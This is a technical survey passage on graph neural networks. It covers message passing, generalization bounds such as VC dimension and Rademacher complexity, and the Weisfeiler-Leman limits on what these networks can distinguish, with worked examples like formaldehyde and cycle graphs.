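# Generalization Bounds and Expressive Limits of Graph Neural Networks

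## Message-passing networks and the generalization gap

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and in most applications each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A molecule, for example, is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Theory about GNNs has developed along two lines. The first concerns expressive power, meaning which graphs or nodes a network can tell apart, and which functions it can approximate, with some choice of weights. The second concerns generalization, meaning how far a network's error on its training sample can differ from its error on new data.

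*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) begins with the two tasks that cover most applications. In a graph-level task, the network receives a whole graph and returns one label. For example, the standard benchmark QM9 contains about 134,000 small organic molecules, each with 13 properties such as the energy needed to pull its atoms apart. Chemists computed these properties with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics that takes around an hour for one of the larger molecules in the set. The network has to predict these properties from the molecule alone.

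In a node-level task, the input is usually one large graph with labels on its nodes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, a citation network with 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each document belongs to one of seven classes. They trained their network on the labels of 20 documents per class, 140 in all, and tested it on 1,000 others. The unlabelled documents and their links are present during training, so this is transductive learning, which means predicting missing labels within a fixed, known set of points.

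### Message passing

The nodes of a graph have no natural order. Two chemists may number the atoms of one molecule differently, and a prediction should not depend on whose numbering the computer happens to store. Most GNNs secure this by message passing: each node repeatedly updates its feature vector from those of its neighbours, by a rule that ignores the order of the neighbours. A network of this kind is a message-passing network (MPNN). Write $x_v^{(0)}$ for the initial features of node $v$ and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ for the set of its neighbours. Layer $\ell$ then computes

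$$x_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{UPD}^{(\ell)}\Big(x_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(\ell)}\big(\{\!\{x_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\!\}\big)\Big).$$

The double braces stand for a multiset, an unordered collection that may hold the same item several times, so two hydrogen neighbours count as two. The aggregation AGG condenses this multiset into one vector, for example by a sum, an average or a maximum. The update UPD combines the result with the node's own vector. Both functions may contain trainable weights, which all nodes share. After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends only on what lies within $L$ steps of the node.

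For a node-level task, a small final network turns $x_v^{(L)}$ into a label. A graph-level task needs one more step, the readout, which condenses all node vectors into a single vector for the graph and must also ignore their order:

$$x_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{x_v^{(L)} : v \in G\}\!\}\big).$$

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gave the framework its name and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. In the paper's version, the aggregation is a sum of messages $M(x_v, x_u, e_{uv})$, where $e_{uv}$ describes the edge, such as whether a bond is single or double. The paper's best network predicted 11 of the 13 properties in QM9 to within chemical accuracy, an error target chemists had already agreed on.

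Much of the theory concerns a simpler member of the family. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling the neighbours' vectors enter with fixed weights. Stack the node vectors as the rows of a matrix $X^{(\ell)}$. One layer is then

$$X^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(S\,X^{(\ell-1)}\,W^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad S_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\deg(u)+1)(\deg(v)+1)}}\ \text{ if } u=v \text{ or } u,v \text{ share an edge},$$

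with $S_{uv}=0$ otherwise. Here $\deg(u)$ is the number of neighbours of $u$, and $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The matrix $S$ is the diffusion matrix: it says how features spread along edges. Training changes only the weight matrix $W^{(\ell)}$.

Kipf and Welling first arrived at a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Multiplying by such a matrix repeatedly can make the numbers in a deep network explode, so they linked each node to itself before normalizing by degree. These self-links produce the "+1" in the formula for $S$ and keep every eigenvalue between -1 and 1.

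Formaldehyde is small enough to work through by hand. Its carbon atom bonds to one oxygen and two hydrogens, so the graph has four nodes and three edges. Carbon and oxygen get the features (1, 0), for "heavy atom", and each hydrogen gets (0, 1). Carbon has three neighbours and the other atoms have one each, so the diffusion matrix has 1/4 for carbon with itself, 1/2 for each other atom with itself, and $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 2}\approx 0.354$ for each bond. Carbon's first feature becomes $1/4 + 0.354 = 0.604$, from itself and oxygen, and its second becomes $2/\sqrt{8}\approx 0.707$, from the two hydrogens. A weight matrix with a single column then turns each atom's two features into one number, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

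| Atom | Initial features | After diffusion | Output with weights (1, −1) | Output with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0) | (0.604, 0.707) | 0 | 1.311 |
| Oxygen | (1, 0) | (0.854, 0) | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Each hydrogen | (0, 1) | (0.354, 0.5) | 0 | 0.854 |

With a sum readout, the molecule's value is 0.854 under the first weights and about 3.87 under the second. Carbon and oxygen start with identical features, but one layer separates them because their neighbourhoods differ. The weights (1, −1) separate oxygen from hydrogen but the weights (1, 1) do not, which is why expressive power is defined by what *some* choice of weights can separate. No choice separates the two hydrogens, however many layers follow, because they have the same features and the same neighbour. Colour refinement, an older procedure for comparing graphs, makes this limit exact.

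### Training error and expected error

Each setting of an architecture's weights gives one function from graphs to predictions. The architecture's hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all such functions. Training selects one of them based on a sample.

The usual model of a graph-level task supposes $N$ labelled graphs $(G_1,y_1),\dots,(G_N,y_N)$ that come independently from one unknown probability distribution. A loss function $\mathrm{loss}(f(G),y)$ scores each prediction; for classification it is typically 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training error and the expected error of a function $f$ are

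$$\hat R(f) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{loss}(f(G_i),y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G,y)}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(G),y)\big],$$

and the generalization gap is the difference $R(f)-\hat R(f)$. A small gap does not make a good predictor. A classifier that ignores the molecule and tosses a coin errs about half the time on the training sample and half the time on new molecules, so its gap is close to zero. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) puts the definition, a classifier generalizes well when its training error is a good estimate of its true error, whatever that error may be.

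For a function that someone fixed before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control. The $N$ losses are then independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from its expectation:

$$\Pr\big[R(f)-\hat R(f)\ge t\big]\le e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. For 1,000 graphs and 95 percent confidence, this bound is 0.039.

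Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the trained network, because training uses the labels to choose the network. For example, suppose coin tosses decide the labels of ten molecules, and a class contains 1,024 classifiers, one for each of the $2^{10}$ ways to label them. Each classifier matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024, which is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. But for every outcome of the tosses, some classifier in the class matches all ten labels, and a learner that minimizes training error will choose it. The chosen classifier has a training error of 0 and an expected error of one half on further coin-toss labels.

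The technical fault is the assumption of independence. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* that once the sample has determined $f$, every term in the training error depends on the whole sample. Nagarajan (2021) attributes the same fault to the order of the steps in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, since the sample must be fixed before the trained function can be named, and applying the inequality then treats that fixed sample as if it were still random.

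Held-out data avoid the problem because the function is fixed before it is evaluated on the new graphs. Practitioners measure generalization this way, and it works very well for this purpose. Nagarajan objects that it doesn't explain how the learner, with only the training data, came to do well on the rest. A theoretical bound should use only the information available to the learner.

### Uniform convergence

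The standard repair is to control the gap for every function in the class at once. Whichever function training selects, the guarantee then already covers it. This is uniform convergence, and its object is the worst gap in the class,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,\big|R(f)-\hat R(f)\big|.$$

For a finite class the argument takes one line. The probability that at least one function has a gap above $t$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $|\mathcal{F}|\,e^{-2Nt^2}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class satisfies

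$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For the 1,024 classifiers and ten molecules, the last term is 0.70 at 95 percent confidence, which is above the true gap of 0.5. With 1,000 molecules, it falls to 0.07. The term depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm.

Uniform convergence also says how good the chosen function is compared with its rivals. Let $\hat f$ have the smallest training error in the class and $f^*$ the smallest expected error, and suppose all gaps are at most $\varepsilon$ in size. Then

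$$R(\hat f)\le \hat R(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le \hat R(f^*)+\varepsilon\le R(f^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat f$ minimizes the training error. The estimation error, which is the error of $\hat f$ minus that of the best function in the class, $f^*$, is therefore at most twice the worst gap. The remaining error is that of $f^*$, which depends on which functions the architecture can express.

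A neural network with real-valued weights has an infinite hypothesis class, so $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is useless here. Capacity measures replace it with something finite.

### VC dimension

Even an infinite set of functions can label a given sample in only finitely many ways. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a theory on this observation. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) recounts that in 1971 they linked uniform convergence to the capacity measure now called the VC dimension.

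A class of two-valued classifiers *shatters* a set of $m$ inputs if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to label them, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Classifiers that split the plane by a straight line have VC dimension 3 because they shatter any three points that do not lie on one line, but no set of four. The number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension. Classifiers given by the sign of $\sin(\omega t)$ have a single parameter $\omega$ but infinite VC dimension, because for every $m$ there are $m$ points that can be labelled in all $2^m$ ways by varying $\omega$. For networks that return a real number per graph, Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023), in *WL meet VC*, count an output of at least 2/3 as one label and an output of at most 1/3 as the other. An architecture then shatters a set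 of graphs if, for every labelling of the set, some choice of weights produces outputs that meet these thresholds.

A finite VC dimension $d$ sharply limits the number of patterns. By a result known as Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension $d$ can label $N\ge d$ inputs in at most $(eN/d)^d$ ways. With $d=50$ and $N=1{,}000$ this allows about $10^{87}$ labellings out of the roughly $10^{301}$ that exist. The logarithm of this count takes the place of $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$. In the form given by Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, the bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

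$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(eN/d)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For $d=50$ and 95 percent confidence ($\delta=0.05$), 1,000 training graphs give a first root of $\sqrt{100\ln(54.4)/1000}\approx 0.63$ and a second of 0.04, so expected error exceeds training error by at most about 0.67. With 100,000 graphs, the two roots are 0.093 and 0.004, and the total is about 0.10. The second root would be needed even for a single fixed function, as in Hoeffding's inequality. Nearly all of the rest of the bound comes from using the training data to choose among functions.

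The first root depends only on the ratio $N/d$, so it is 0.093 whenever there are 2,000 examples per unit of VC dimension. A network with VC dimension 100,000 would need 200 million labelled graphs for the same guarantee, about 1,500 times as many as QM9 contains.

A bound is vacuous when it is too large to be informative, such as a bound of 300 percent on an error rate. With $d=50$, the bound above exceeds 1 for samples of fewer than about 330 graphs. The constants also matter. For 1,000 graphs, an older version of the VC bound, which Mohri also lists, gives 1.38 instead of 0.67. Even 0.67 is weak for a two-class problem, where random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

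Large bounds can still be informative. Nagarajan suggests checking whether a bound changes with the true gap, for example whether it shrinks as the sample grows and stays the same when extra parameters leave the gap unchanged. But he also constructs settings in which networks generalize well and every bound based on uniform convergence is vacuous. Tighter constants would not help in those settings, because the limitation comes from uniform convergence itself.

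### Rademacher complexity and margin

The VC dimension takes no account of which graphs actually occur. Rademacher complexity does. Keep the $N$ training graphs, throw away their labels, and assign random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For a class of classifiers with outputs $\pm1$, the empirical Rademacher complexity is the best agreement with these random labels, averaged over the signs:

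$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f(G_i)\Big].$$

A single function scores 0, because it agrees with random labels as often as it disagrees. A class that shatters the sample scores 1. The class that contains only "every molecule is toxic" and "no molecule is toxic" scores about 0.025 on 1,000 molecules, since random signs are never quite balanced. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $f$ in the class satisfy

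$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Some texts put a factor of 2 before the complexity term. This factor is correct when the term is the complexity of the losses. For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$, the losses have half the complexity of the classifiers, so the factor cancels when the bound uses the classifiers' complexity instead.

The proof starts from the fact that replacing one training graph changes the worst gap by at most $1/N$, so the worst gap stays close to its average over samples. To bound that average, we draw a second sample of $N$ graphs and use its error in place of the expected error. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their $i$-th graphs flips the sign of the $i$-th term in the difference between their errors but changes nothing on average. The average gap between the samples therefore depends on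 how well the class can fit random signs, which is why random labels appear in the bound. The VC bound follows because a class that produces at most $K$ labellings of any $N$ inputs has Rademacher complexity at most $\sqrt{2\ln K/N}$, and Sauer's lemma bounds $K$.

Both bounds so far consider only whether each prediction is right or wrong and ignore the size of the network's output. If $f(G)$ is a real number whose sign gives the predicted label, the margin of an example with label $y = \pm 1$ is $y\,f(G)$. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and then grows with the example's distance from the decision boundary. With more than two classes, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Margin bounds pick a threshold $\gamma$ and count every training example with a margin below $\gamma$ as an error. A larger $\gamma$ can increase this training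 error, but it shrinks the complexity term.

A margin is meaningful only relative to the network's scale, since doubling the last weight matrix doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Bounds therefore compare the margin with how strongly the network can amplify differences in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs; for ReLU it is 1. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A GCN layer can stretch distances by at most the spectral norm of $S$ times that of $W$, and these factors multiply over $L$ layers. For formaldehyde, the plain adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each bond and 0 elsewhere, has spectral norm $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, while the normalized $S$ has spectral norm 1. Over ten layers, the plain matrix could stretch distances by a factor of up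 to 243, not counting the weights.

### Does finer discrimination cost data?

The inequality $R(\hat f)\le R(f^*)+2\varepsilon$ connects the two lines of theory. Greater expressive power can lower $R(f^*)$, the best error the architecture allows, but it can also enlarge the hypothesis class and so increase $\varepsilon$. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, describe this as the trade-off between bias and variance. If an architecture gives two graphs the same output under all weights, it can never label them differently, and Morris and colleagues conclude that no shattered set can contain both. An architecture that separates more graphs can therefore have larger shattered sets.

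In the worst case, a class with a larger VC dimension $d$ needs more data. Mohri quotes a theorem that for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64 over samples of size $N$, the algorithm's error exceeds that of the best function in the class by more than $\sqrt{d/(320N)}$. But the theorem only shows that such a distribution exists, and molecules and citation networks may be distributed very differently. Trained networks are also not typical members of their class. On Cora, a two-layer GCN has at least 1,440 weights for its 140 labels, because each document has 1,433 features, yet Kipf and Welling found that it classified unlabelled documents better than earlier methods. These results leave open whether a network that separates more graphs, and so can fit more functions, needs more data on the graphs that people actually have.

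## Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart, 1968–2019

Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one turns it into the other. An MPNN ignores the numbering, so isomorphic graphs always get the same output. Some graphs that are not isomorphic also get the same output, whatever the weights, and an algorithm much older than GNNs identifies them. Stephen Unger used it in a 1964 program for comparing graphs, and in 1965 H. L. Morgan described it in a chemistry journal as a way to give each molecule a unique description. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published a more general method in 1968. The algorithm that Unger and Morgan used is now called colour refinement or the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL).

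### Colour refinement

Every node starts with a colour that stands for its features. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its current colour and on the multiset of its neighbours' colours:

$$c_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\{c_u^{(t-1)} : u\in\mathcal{N}(v)\}\!\}\Big).$$

HASH can be any function that gives different pairs different colours. Once two nodes have different colours, their colours stay different, because each new colour encodes the old one. The algorithm stops when a round does not increase the number of colours, which happens after at most $n$ rounds. To compare two graphs, one runs it on both with the same HASH and counts the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic, but non-isomorphic graphs can also have equal counts. *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds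 for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) gives a version of the test that takes time $O((n+m)\log n)$ for a graph with $m$ edges.

A path and a star on four nodes both have three edges, but colour refinement separates them in one round. That round colours each node by its number of neighbours. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one node with three.

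The algorithm cannot tell a six-node cycle from two separate triangles. All twelve nodes start with the same colour, and each has two neighbours of that colour, so after one round they still share a single colour. The algorithm then stops, with six nodes of that one colour in each graph. The same happens with any two regular graphs (graphs in which all nodes have the same degree) that have the same degree and number of nodes.

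Colour refinement also cannot distinguish some molecules, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. In decalin, two six-membered carbon rings share a bond, while in bicyclopentyl a bond joins two separate five-membered rings. In each molecule, two carbons have three carbon neighbours, four carbons are next to one of these two, and the remaining four are one step further away. Colour refinement divides the carbons of both molecules into these three groups and cannot split them further.

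### No MPNN goes further

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) connected this algorithm to GNNs. Both papers were released in October 2018 and appeared at conferences the following year. They proved that message passing cannot distinguish nodes that colour refinement fails to distinguish. If two nodes have the same colour after $\ell$ rounds, every MPNN gives them the same vector after $\ell$ layers, for every choice of AGG, UPD and weights.

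The proof is by induction on the layers. The claim holds at layer 0 because the colours stand for the features. Suppose it holds for $\ell-1$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after $\ell$ rounds. HASH never gives different pairs the same colour, so after $\ell-1$ rounds $u$ and $v$ had the same colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption, equal colours mean equal vectors, so AGG and UPD receive the same inputs at $u$ and $v$ and return the same vector. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, READOUT receives the same multiset of vectors from both, so the outputs are equal.

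The GCN of Kipf and Welling can be one round ahead of colour refinement, as Jegelka notes, because its diffusion matrix contains the degrees of a node's neighbours, which colour refinement takes into account only in the second round. The final limit on what it can distinguish is still the same. Extra layers do not raise this limit, since nodes that share a colour when colour refinement stops will share a vector at every depth.

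The limit also applies to single nodes. Morris and colleagues point out that in a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node cycle, all seven nodes get the same colour. No MPNN can therefore learn to label the nodes that lie in triangles. Jegelka attributes this weakness to the messages, which do not identify the node they came from. A message that travels around a triangle returns to its origin after three steps, but nothing in it shows that it started there.

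### Reaching the limit

Xu and colleagues also showed that an MPNN with enough layers separates everything that colour refinement separates if AGG, UPD and READOUT are all injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output. The proof is again by induction. Suppose nodes with different colours have different vectors after $\ell-1$ layers. Two nodes that get different colours in round $\ell$ then differ either in their own vectors or in the multisets of their neighbours' vectors, so injective AGG and UPD give them different vectors after layer $\ell$.

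The remaining step is to find an injective function of a multiset. A sum works if a suitable function $f$ transforms each item first. For example, if no node has more than nine neighbours, $f$ can map carbon to 0.1, hydrogen to 0.01 and oxygen to 0.001. The carbon atom in formaldehyde has two hydrogens and an oxygen as neighbours, so its sum is 0.021, and the digits give the number of neighbours of each kind. The general proof uses $f(x)=B^{-Z(x)}$, where $Z$ numbers the possible features and $B$ exceeds the size of every multiset.

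Based on this construction, Xu and colleagues designed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), with the layer

$$x_v^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(\ell)})\,x_v^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}x_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big).$$

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary neural network with several layers, and it can approximate the functions that the proof requires. The factor $1+\epsilon$ distinguishes the node's own vector from its neighbours' vectors. With an irrational $\epsilon$ and the $f$ above, the total determines both.

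Mean and maximum cannot replace the sum, because they lose information that no later layer can recover. Represent green neighbours by (1, 0) and red ones by (0, 1):

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, red | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| green, red, red | (1, 2) | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 1) |
| green, green, red, red | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

The mean preserves only the proportions of the colours, and the maximum preserves only which colours occur. Summing alone is not sufficient either. The multisets {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3} both add up to 5, and Xu and colleagues proved that a single linear map followed by ReLU, without a bias term, never separates them. GIN therefore uses an MLP with at least two layers.

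Xu and colleagues tested the difference on discussion threads from Reddit, with users as nodes and replies as edges. All nodes had the same feature, so only the structure could help identify the community a thread came from. Networks that averaged neighbours' features scored 50.0 percent with two classes and 20.0 percent with five, the same as guessing. A GIN scored 92.4 and 57.5 percent. With node degrees as features, an averaging network rose to 71.2 and 41.3 percent. Averaging loses much less information when neighbours rarely have the same features, which Xu and colleagues suggest is one reason it works well for classifying documents.

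Morris and colleagues reached the limit with a simpler layer, $\sigma(x_vW_1+\sum_u x_uW_2)$, by choosing weights that keep the vectors of different colours linearly independent. A linear map can then give every colour its own coordinate, and summing over the neighbours counts the neighbours of each colour. Their construction needs up to $2n$ entries per vector for a graph with $n$ nodes, and twice as many layers as rounds if $\sigma$ is ReLU. Xu's construction uses very short vectors but needs many digits of precision. Jegelka reports that, for real-valued features and continuous functions, a sum can represent every function of a multiset only if the vectors have at least as many entries as the largest multiset has items. For an MPNN, the largest multiset has $D$ items, where $D$ is the maximum degree.

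### From separating graphs to approximating functions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*, proved that asking which functions a network can approximate is nearly the same as asking which graphs it can tell apart. Suppose a class of functions can approximate every function on graphs with $n$ nodes whose values do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Then it can approximate the function that equals 1 on a graph $G$ and 0 on all graphs not isomorphic to $G$, and an approximation to within 0.1 separates $G$ from all of them.

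For the converse, suppose that the features take finitely many values and that for any two non-isomorphic graphs some function in the class takes different values. Fix a graph $G$, and for each graph $G'$ not isomorphic to it choose a function $h_{G'}$ that separates the two. Then

$$d_G(H)=\sum_{G'}\big|h_{G'}(H)-h_{G'}(G)\big|$$

is zero if $H$ is isomorphic to $G$ and positive otherwise. If $\delta$ is its smallest positive value, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-d_G(H)/\delta)$ is 1 for $G$ and 0 for every other graph. Adding up such functions, each multiplied by the desired value at its graph, produces any target. Chen and colleagues need two extra network layers for this step, or three when features vary continuously over a bounded range. The construction proves existence but is no practical recipe, as there are already about 12 million non-isomorphic graphs with ten nodes.

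No MPNN separates the six-node cycle from two triangles, so none can approximate the number of connected components. The correct values are 1 and 2, but an MPNN gives both graphs the same output, which must be off by at least 0.5 on one of them. The argument also works with 1-WL classes in place of isomorphism classes, so on any finite set of graphs, a GIN with a few extra layers can match any function that is constant on each 1-WL class. Later work therefore counts these classes to measure capacity.

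A network that separated all non-isomorphic graphs would solve the graph isomorphism problem. *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (Zhukovskii, 2026) reports that the best known worst-case algorithm, by László Babai, takes time $\exp(O(\log^3 n))$. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, so universal approximation is likely to require a lot of computation.

### Properties out of reach

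Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, identified familiar graph properties that MPNNs cannot decide because of this limit. In their definition, a network decides a property if it gives different outputs for any two graphs that differ in it. One pair of graphs that differ in the property but get the same output therefore proves that the network cannot decide it. The six-node cycle and the two triangles differ in the lengths of their shortest and longest cycles (6 against 3) and in the number of cycles. Only the triangles contain a 3-clique, which is three nodes all joined to each other. Decalin has two rings that share an edge, and bicyclopentyl does not. MPNNs therefore cannot decide any of these properties. Garg and colleagues also ruled out the diameter (the largest distance between two nodes) and the radius (the distance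 from the most central node to the node furthest from it).

Two refinements of message passing have similar limits. In one, each node numbers its neighbours and can treat their messages differently. This separates the six-node cycle from the triangles under some numberings but not others, and Garg and colleagues found numberings under which the network still cannot decide any of the properties above. The other, DimeNet, was designed for molecules and uses distances and the angles between bonds. It separates the pairs of graphs that numbering fails to separate, but it fails on another pair, which shows that it cannot decide the shortest or longest cycle, diameter, radius or number of cycles.

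Jegelka reports that MPNNs also cannot count the occurrences of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, except stars. They can count stars because the number of stars depends only on node degrees. For example, a node with $d$ neighbours is the centre of $d(d-1)/2$ stars with two leaves.

These are worst-case results. A network that cannot determine the length of the shortest cycle in every graph may still predict it well on a particular dataset, if graphs in that dataset with different shortest cycle lengths also have different colours.

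### Ways past the limit

Colouring groups of nodes can separate more graphs than colouring single nodes. The $k$-dimensional test, $k$-WL, colours every ordered $k$-tuple of nodes. The initial colour records the nodes' features and which of them are joined by edges. In each round, the algorithm looks at all tuples formed by replacing one entry with another node, and collects their colours separately for each of the $k$ positions. With $k=3$, the initial colours already show which triples are triangles, so the test distinguishes the six-node cycle from the two triangles before the first round. In the numbering that Morris and colleagues use, 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, but each further increase in $k$ separates additional graphs, although no fixed $k$ separates all non-isomorphic graphs.

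The amount of computation grows quickly, since there are $n^k$ tuples with $kn$ neighbours each. A molecule with 30 atoms and $k=3$ has 27,000 triples and needs about 2.4 million colour look-ups per round, whereas an MPNN sends around 60 messages per layer. Cora, with 2,708 documents, would have about 20 billion triples. Morris and colleagues reduced the computation in their $k$-GNNs by using unordered sets, of which the molecule has 4,060, and by offering a local version that only exchanges nodes joined by an edge. Morris and Rattan (2019), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, later found a local variant that is faster and separates more graphs than the original $k$-WL.

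Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, obtained the power of 3-WL while storing vectors only for pairs of nodes. Their network multiplies matrices indexed by these pairs. Each entry $(u,v)$ of a product is a sum over all third nodes $w$, so the network takes triples into account without storing them. For a graph with $n$ nodes, memory grows as $n^2$ and time grows as $n^3$ with ordinary matrix multiplication. The multiplication matters because Chen and colleagues showed that a standard family of networks on pairs that lacks it cannot separate regular graphs of the same size and degree.

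A second approach leaves message passing unchanged and adds features to the nodes. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (2020) uses counts of small subgraphs, such as the number of triangles or six-membered rings that contain a node. These are counted once per graph, before training. Checking every ordered choice of six atoms in a 30-atom molecule would take hundreds of millions of steps. Following bonds from each atom takes at most $nD^5$ steps for $n$ atoms with at most $D$ bonds each, or about 31,000 for this molecule if $D = 4$. This advantage disappears in dense graphs. The designer also has to choose the right patterns. Triangle counts separate a six-node cycle from two triangles, but not an eight-node cycle from two four-node cycles, because none of these contains a triangle.

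Finally, every node can get a unique identifier, which lets it detect when its own messages return. Jegelka describes a result by Andreas Loukas that such networks can compute anything a computer can on connected graphs, if their functions are powerful enough, their depth is at least the graph's diameter and their width is unlimited. Some tasks remain hard for networks of limited size. Detecting cycles, for example, requires depth times width to grow at least as fast as $n/\log n$. Identifiers add little computation to a layer, but they make the output depend on which node got which identifier, and the network has to learn to ignore this during training.

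Random identifiers restore the symmetry on average, because every numbering is equally likely. On graphs of a fixed size, networks that use them can approximate every function that ignores the numbering, with high probability. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) showed that this does not extend to all sizes at once for networks whose sensitivity to the initial features does not grow with the graph, which include the standard mean and maximum architectures. If the identifiers are random colours from a palette of $q$, some pairs of $n$-node graphs take $\exp(\Omega(n/q^{10}))$ runs to tell apart, although 3-WL separates them. Conversely, for every $k$ there is a pair that $k$-WL cannot tell apart but that a network with two random colours separates in a single run.

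### How many graphs collide

Collisions are very rare among all graphs. László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved that colour refinement gives each node its own colour in almost every graph. That is, if a graph is chosen uniformly at random from all graphs on $n$ numbered nodes, the probability that any two nodes share a colour tends to zero as $n$ grows. *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010) gives the rates. For large $n$, two rounds fail with probability below $n^{-1/7}$, and three rounds with probability below $2^{-cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. A graph whose nodes all have different colours cannot collide with a non-isomorphic graph. If another graph has the same colours, matching nodes by colour also matches their neighbours, so the two graphs are isomorphic.

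Real graphs differ from these random ones, in which each node has an edge to about half of the others. An atom has only a few bonds, and molecules are often symmetric. Sparse graphs are not necessarily a problem, though, since colour refinement separates any two non-isomorphic trees, as Jegelka notes, and the graphs of molecules without rings are trees. Node features also help. Regular graphs are the standard example of failure, but Zhukovskii proved that for almost all of them, when the degree and the number of non-neighbours both grow with $n$, any initial colouring with at least two colours leads to a different colour for every node.

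How often the limit matters depends on the task, and later studies measured this on benchmark datasets. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, reports that the limit is the main obstacle to predicting molecular properties that depend on counting rings. For many node-level tasks, it reports that the obstacle is instead a shortage of data or over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the vectors of different nodes too similar.

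## The first capacity bounds: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, 2018–2020

Colour refinement shows which labellings of graphs an MPNN can never produce. Bounding the generalization gap also requires a limit on how many labellings it can produce. *The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks* (Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner, 2018) gave the first such limit for GNNs. Earlier work had shown that recurrent networks, which process sequences, have a larger VC dimension than networks that process single vectors. The paper's upper bounds for GNNs are comparable to those for recurrent networks, even though graphs are more general than sequences.

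The paper concerns the original GNN model of 2009, which uses the same weights at every step of message passing and repeats the steps until the node vectors settle at fixed values. Garg and colleagues point out that the result covers a restricted setting, in which one designated node determines the graph's label.

### Counting regions of weight space

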